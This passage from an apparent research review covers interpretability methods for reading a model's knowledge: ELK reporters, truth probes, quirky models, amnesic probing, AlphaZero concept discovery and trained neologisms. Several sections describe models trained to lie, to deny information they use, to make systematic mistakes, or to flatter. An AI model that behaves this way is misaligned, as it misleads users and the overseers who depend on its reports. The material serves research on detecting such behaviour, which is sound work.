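One could train a second program, a reporter, to read the activations and answer questions about what happened. People would supply the correct answers for situations simple enough for them to judge. The reporter could answer every training question correctly either by translating what the model has computed or by working out what a person who saw the pictures would say. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* calls the first kind of reporter a "direct translator" and the second a "human simulator". The two give different answers only where people are wrong, and the training data for those cases has either no labels or wrong ones.

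A linear truth probe has little capacity to simulate a person, but it may not need to, because the language model may already compute what people would say in order to predict human writing. If that prediction is easier to read from the activations than the model's own estimate of what is true, the probe will probably learn to read the prediction instead.

One proposed way to penalise the human simulator, discussed in the prize results, is to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or whose answers change when the model's activations change. A reporter could earn this reward by using the activations as random numbers to choose among the stories that a person would find plausible.

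Another idea is to do without labels. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If q₁ and q₂ are the probe's outputs for the two, training minimises the average of

(1 − q₁ − q₂)² + min(q₁, q₂)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on LLaMA 30b and got accuracies between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, the probe satisfied both terms by detecting the word "not", giving plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. They also argue more generally that consistency cannot single out truth, because the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not must also add up to 1.

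A truth probe is supposed to show the model's estimate of what is true, and the model can be wrong, so even perfect labels would not be quite the right reference. Levinstein and Herrmann discuss a condition proposed by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that a state represents something only if it could also misrepresent it. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a faithful probe should classify that statement as true, even though this would be scored as an error. Levinstein and Herrmann also describe someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always mistaken. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what he thinks.

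### Quirky language models

Researchers can test a probe on cases where a model's output differs from the truth only if they know both. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. They used 12 sets of questions and eight base models, which gave 96 quirky models.

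Bob's mistakes follow rules that people might apply. When checking addition, he accepts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high. When judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he looks only for words such as "not" and "never" in the second sentence. This rule is modeled on a flaw that other researchers had found in a human-made data set, where the label could be guessed from such words.

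The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output agree, and tested them on Bob's prompts, where they often don't. A probe that had learned to read off the forthcoming answer would therefore fail. They measured success by the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on Alice's prompts with correct labels, and the floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels. Both probes use the last layer, and every score is measured against the correct answers.

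The best probe was a logistic regression that compares the activations for the two possible answers. It recovered 89% of the gap on Bob's prompts. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it only on the hardest quarter of Bob's, to imitate a situation in which people can label only what they understand. The same method reached a ROC AUC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87.

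The probe recovered 92% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling for the sentiment of reviews, but 49% for subtraction and 40% for a set of science questions. For capital cities and authors, the floor and ceiling were so close that the share is meaningless. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% on average, or only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions, so training without labels was no advantage.

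Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those in later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe performed nearly as well as at the best layer. This rule requires only questions like those used for training, so researchers could apply it without examples of the model answering wrongly.

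One set of questions comes close to testing the worry about human opinion. Each prompt asks whether a named person, Alice or Bob, thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, and Bob answers according to whether the city is east of Greenwich. On Bob's prompts, the model is predicting a person's mistaken opinion, but the probe still recovered 92% of the gap on hard questions. This is encouraging evidence that a model can encode the truth separately from someone's opinion, and that a probe can find the truth.

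But every label used to train these probes was correct. The worry in the 2021 report also covers labels that contain annotators' mistakes, for which the results are less reassuring. When the researchers trained probes on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels and tested them on Alice's prompts, the probes tended to keep predicting Bob's answers even though the model had switched to the truth. A probe that learns a systematic mistake can apparently repeat it in contexts where the model is right.

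The models may also be easier to probe than ones that learned their errors in ordinary training. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which adjusts a model through a small number of extra weights and may leave much of the original computation intact. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best method's share on the hard questions fell from 76% to 69% (both figures exclude the largest model).

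Later work has compared probes with simpler ways of getting at the same knowledge. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's sex, while denying that they had it. The most effective techniques started the model's reply for it and let it continue, without looking inside the model. On its Alignment Science Blog in 2025, Anthropic reported that just asking a model whether its own statements were true gave an average ROC AUC of 0.82, even though the test included lies that the researchers had trained the model to tell. A truth probe has to exceed that score to justify the extra work.

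### Varying the correlation on purpose

In ordinary text, nobody knows exactly how strongly truth correlates with being commonly believed. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used artificial text to control how strongly two concepts correlate. They generated 382,459 training sentences from grammar rules, which also supplied labels for tense, active or passive voice, sentiment and subject area, so the labels contained no human error. The researchers then repeated sentences that were both positive and about science until those two properties had the desired correlation. They trained probes on activations from two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested the probes on 1,007 other sentences.

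They measured the correlation between each probe's score and the concept it was supposed to detect, then averaged over concepts. This average stayed about the same until the two concepts had a correlation of 0.5 in the training data, then fell. Probes still did better than sparse autoencoders up to a training correlation of 0.9. One kind of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, was not affected by the training correlation, although it started from a lower level.

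If two yes-or-no properties each apply to half of the sentences, a correlation of 0.5 means that they agree in 75% of cases, and 0.9 means that they agree in 95%. This is only a rough guide, because the science sentences were not half of the total. By this standard, probes cope well with moderate correlations. So it might do little harm if three quarters of the horse photographs show grass and three quarters of the other photographs don't.

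Truth and human opinion are much harder to tell apart. The opinions of the annotators who made ten mistakes in 1,000 statements had a 0.98 correlation with the truth. Better annotators would raise that correlation, so careful labelling reduces label noise but makes the two concepts harder to separate. A useful training set would need many correctly labelled statements that most people get wrong, such as common misconceptions that experts have corrected, though every label would still agree with the experts' own opinions.

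### Removing a property from the activations

None of these scores shows that a model uses what a probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use by deleting a property from the model's activations. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it used from every activation, and repeated this with a new probe until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. If the model used the property, its performance should then drop.

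They studied BERT, a language model that predicts individual words from the surrounding text, and removed grammatical properties from its last layer. In the main test, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT got about 94% of words right before any removal.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after removing as many random directions (%) |
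|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end with 83% to 85% accuracy, but BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Grammatical relations were harder to detect, and removing them made BERT's predictions much worse. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant relation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removing the property (p = 0.87). With only six properties, the test could have missed a moderate relation.

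The result for phrases depends on the task. When the word to be predicted was hidden, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and only retain the information in the last layer.

A common objection is that removal also damages other information, and the last column shows how serious this can be. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Random removal alone reduced accuracy to 12.3%, and the specific effect of grammatical relations was at most the remaining five points. The specific effect of the 45 part-of-speech tags was 44 points.

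Removing random directions controls for how much information the researchers removed, but not for what else they removed with it. Removing a probe's directions also removes part of any correlated features the probe relied on. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the correct value of the deleted property and retraining the part that predicts words. If the removal had deleted nothing else important, accuracy should have recovered. It reached 92.7% for the 45 tags but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had clearly destroyed other information too. Even the 92.7% slightly overstates the recovery, since retraining improved the undamaged model by 3 to 4 points.

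### Steering along truth directions

Researchers can also push activations along a direction instead of removing it, as Ying and colleagues did with the directions they had found. Pushing along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing along the general direction, which separates true from false in all their data, made the model slightly worse by this measure. They suggest that models may encode general truth without using it to produce true answers. If so, the direction that best matches the labels across all the data is not the one that most affects the model's answers.

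Two directions can also agree with the labels about equally well but affect the model's output very differently. Mallen and colleagues compared logistic regression with a simpler method, which subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. On the hard questions in Bob's prompts, the two recovered almost the same share of the gap, 68% and 69%. But changing activations along the simpler method's direction had a far greater effect on the model's output. Logistic regression uses whatever combination of activations best predicts the label, which can include parts that the model barely uses.

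Steering that changes the output may change more than the intended concept. Mueller and colleagues steered individual features from sparse autoencoders. Most of these features predicted only one of the four concepts in the artificial sentences, but steering one often changed several concepts at once. Truth directions need the same check, especially because true statements are also the ones to which a model should answer "yes". If steering along a truth direction makes a model agree with more true statements, researchers still need to check whether it also agrees with more false ones.

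## AlphaZero's chess ideas: concepts that have no human name

Probes trained on labels, including truth probes, can find only distinctions that people already make. Annotators left ship masts out of their outlines, but people still had a name for them. Barez and colleagues treat only some of a network's concepts as understandable to people, and note that researchers have hardly explored the others, even where they matter to what the model computes.

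Chess is a good place to look for concepts that have no human name, because people have studied the game for centuries and programs now play it far better than they do. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, uses "concept" for any unit of knowledge that helps solve a task, whether or not anyone has a word for it.

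### Finding directions without labels

AlphaZero's search takes the place of the labels, since it ranks one line of play above the others. Schut and colleagues assumed that the chosen line often has more of some property than the lines AlphaZero rejects. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ its activations after t moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for the direction v that

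minimises |v₁| + |v₂| + … , subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

For example, if the chosen plan makes White's pieces more active than the alternative does, a direction for activity should satisfy the inequalities. If a plan aims to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequalities. Minimising the sum pushes most of the weights to zero. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the inequalities as written, so the actual computation presumably requires a small margin. The researchers also added worse lines that branch off from the chosen one a few moves later, so fewer directions satisfy all the inequalities.

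The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. If an idea separates the two versions, AlphaZero learned it late in training.

To choose layers, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. In layer 19, there were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters', although the raw boards from the two sets varied in almost equal numbers of directions. They treat the count as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. The proxy is very rough because an odd arrangement of pieces can add a direction without involving any idea.

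### Can another network learn it, and is it new?

Many directions found in this way represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. For each direction, the researchers collected "prototypes", other positions whose chosen and rejected lines satisfy the same inequalities. Even a meaningless direction would have some prototypes. If each inequality were a coin toss, ten of them would all hold in about one position in 1,000, and a large collection of games would contain many such positions.

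The researchers therefore tested whether a student model could learn from the prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's preferred move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned to play the prototypes more slowly. They discarded the 97.6% of directions that failed this test.

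The control shows that the prototypes are good training material, but it doesn't establish that each concept's prototypes teach that particular concept, because students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. Training a student on one concept's prototypes and testing it on another's would show how much of what it learns is specific to the first concept.

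The second filter was meant to select ideas that are new to people. The researchers took the main directions of variation in the activations from each set of games and measured how well a weighted sum of them could reproduce v:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept v if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 1,000 initial directions, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

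This measures novelty in the games people play, but a grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom arises in play. The comparison may also favour AlphaZero's games, because the researchers computed v from positions in those games. Even a familiar idea might therefore be slightly easier to reproduce from them, and the filter accepts any positive difference.

### Testing four world champions

The final test involved four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

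| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The journal gives the last change as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.) Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Each player had different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

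The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which the journal gives a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because even the most uniform set of gains and losses that fits these counts has a standard error of about 0.32. At 0.32, the average would still be 2.7 standard errors above zero, but this assumes that the 13 results are independent. They may not be, because each player contributed three or four of them. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

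A bigger problem is that Schut and colleagues report no control group for the grandmasters. The student network had a comparison with random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions or solved two sets of puzzles without studying anything in between. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice alone, or from a general lesson, such as that the natural move is usually wrong in these puzzles. They raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway. They may be right, but the first player found none of AlphaZero's moves before seeing any of its answers, so a general lesson could still have helped a lot. To test this, a second group of strong players could study surprising AlphaZero moves from unrelated positions and then take the same final test.

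### What the players may have learned

One puzzle illustrates these ideas. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5 and retreats to e3 only after a black pawn attacks it by advancing to h6. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the position of Black's king. In AlphaZero's main line, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it is not.

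In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares the sacrifice of a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before and two of the four afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit that what the examples share may not be clear. Their best description involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals. They also computed a graph relating the concept to ones people had already labelled, and found links to "space" and "recapture".

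Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues argue that a combination of old ideas can be new, and that any description in words will sound familiar because words are tied to existing ideas. This is plausible, but it means that no description, however familiar, could count against the claim of novelty. The claim then rests on the comparison of games and on the reactions of the grandmasters, who called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural".

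### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines each have concepts the other lacks. Their example of a machine's concept is whatever lay behind move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised the top human players. They expect even concepts that seem shared to differ on closer inspection.

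If so, a familiar label encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Someone who reads that name will assume that the neuron treats irony or faint praise as a person would. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather call it something like "sentiment-M", as a reminder that its differences from human sentiment are still unknown. The same habit might have helped the researchers who found a "horse" direction that responded to fields. Even with a new name, someone still has to test the neuron on ironic texts to find out what the differences are.

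They also want words that people can reuse and combine. A complete account of a network's arithmetic is too detailed for this, and a word like "thing" is too general. A language model first converts each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. As a proof of concept, they added a new word to Gemma, a language model from Google, and collected prompts containing it, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They then adjusted only the new word's embedding until the model favoured the preferred responses. They kept the rest of the model frozen, so its behaviour without the word did not change.

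They trained three such words:

- The length word replaced "ensure" in requests for 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. With the ordinary word, Gemma never met the limits on the test questions. With the new one, many more of its responses did.
- The diversity word asked for a response different from earlier ones. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number chosen at random. The new word increased the variety of guesses substantially. Truly random guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses.
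- The third word was meant to capture Gemma's own idea of a good answer. Gemma scored several of its responses to each question, and the highest and lowest became the preferred and rejected ones. Asked for "extremely good" responses in this sense, Gemma produced ones to which it gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5. "Extremely not good" responses averaged 3.2.

The words for length and diversity express human concepts, and anyone can check them by counting. Only the third word expresses a machine's concept, and it is checked against the model's own score. Its effect is modest, partly because Gemma tends to give everything a 4. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim do not report scores for the ordinary word "good", so it is unclear whether the new word captures anything that "good" does not. The new word was still informative in one case. When a request used it to ask for a "not good" tiramisu recipe,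 Gemma refused, and refusals were often the responses it scored lowest.

Models also struggle with unfamiliar words. According to *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), Zheng and colleagues found that replacing one word in a sentence with a recently coined word of similar meaning nearly halved machine translation performance.

### A long description may do as well

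Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that any concept may be describable in existing words, but they defend inventing new ones because the longer descriptions would be cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, which would make conversation difficult, and they could not form compounds such as "houseboat" and "courthouse".

A follow-up study offers some evidence. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven behaviours in a newer, quite small version of Gemma. The model could often define the words when asked, although its training had included no definitions. They also asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model, Gemini, combine the answers into one long description. To test a description, they put it in the prompt in place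 of the new word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples each wording closed.

| Behaviour | New word (%) | Long description (%) | Best single-word synonym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
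| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The new words average higher than the long descriptions only because of the row for frequent use of "like". Without that row, the descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%. That concept is easy to express in English as "use the word 'like' a lot", but the questionnaire didn't elicit it.

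The experiment could hardly have shown that existing words are inadequate, because the researchers had produced the training examples by describing each behaviour to a language model in English. A better candidate for a concept that English lacks a word for is one they trained a new word to express: responses to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference response. This is easy to define, but it is hard to explain how to write such a response. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt. For short answers, the examples worked better, succeeding 92% of the time compared with 74% for the new word. The most relevant comparison would have been with a long description of the Gemini concept, which the researchers did not test.

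Gemma suggested some strange synonyms. In an early trial with a word for one-sentence answers, it offered "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut Gemini's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" seemed to them unrelated to brevity, but they do not report asking other people what a "lack answer" might be.

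### Do models converge on human concepts?

Another objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models grow. We have good reason to expect this of language models, because they learn from human writing. AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas are weak evidence against the objection, because AlphaZero learned without human games. Even without them, McGrath and colleagues could predict many human chess concepts from its activations.

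Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that models will probably keep reacting to changes in a prompt that mean nothing to people. They also argue that superhuman systems will widen the gap, since by definition these systems can do things we don't know how to do. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a program could become superhuman without new concepts by applying familiar ones to many more positions. Schut and colleagues list sheer computing power as one possible source of superhuman ability.

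Much of the recent evidence compares models with one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models with different designs and training data represent the world more similarly as they improve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus about what the models are converging on.

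How much networks converge also depends on the measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores that shuffled data produce by chance, which serves the same purpose as a control task. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks' representations still matched in which inputs were closest together, but not in how far apart those inputs were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that this contrast is hard to interpret because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

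Models could agree with one another and still differ from people. If Gemma and Gemini both treat "lack" as meaning brevity, that is a small example, although Google made both models and they may have learned from similar data.

Direct comparisons show partial agreement between models and people. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) had people and models rate words on a range of dimensions. Larger models matched the human ratings better, but size explained only about 16% of the variation in agreement (R² = 0.158), and agreement differed across dimensions. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared which sentences people and models treat as similar. Correlations between groups of people were 0.75 to 0.85, and models agreed with people less. For sarcasm and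 young people's slang, the correlations between models and people were 0.55 to 0.75 in the second of two studies, an improvement on the first.

These studies cannot detect a concept that only a model has, because people chose the words, sentences and rating scales. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), a larger comparison, has the same limit. It collected 35,000 similarity judgements from each of 77 models, all about objects that already have names. A model could match people on every judgement and still use distinctions elsewhere that people don't.

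### Prediction, teaching and control as references

Without annotations, researchers can still check a person's grasp of a concept against the model. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests having people learn a concept by questioning the model and then predict whether the concept applies to new examples. For "superhuman chess concept 23", the correct answer for each new board would come from AlphaZero's activations. These answers would have no label noise, because the concept is defined as whatever the network computes. But people can rely on correlated features just as probes do. Someone might predict the bishop concept fairly well by looking for boards where a quiet move seems possible. Pairs of boards that differ in one detail, like those Chen and colleagues built for atari, would make this shortcut less reliable.

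Teaching is a harder test than prediction because the learner has to find the right move, not just recognise the idea. It also shows whether the concept is useful to people. A failure is harder to interpret than a success. The two concepts on which the grandmasters' scores fell may be meaningless, but four examples may also have been too few, or the later puzzles may have been harder.

Control is the easiest of the three to measure, since it only requires inserting a word or description and checking the output. It also does not require understanding. Someone who knows that "lack" shortens answers can use it without knowing why it works or what else it does. A description can also change the output in the measured way without meaning the same thing as the word. The long description for wrong answers scored 127%, more than the examples it came from. It included requests for random words, strings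 of characters and misspellings. Such answers are certainly wrong, but the score does not show whether they are wrong in the way the new word was trained to produce.
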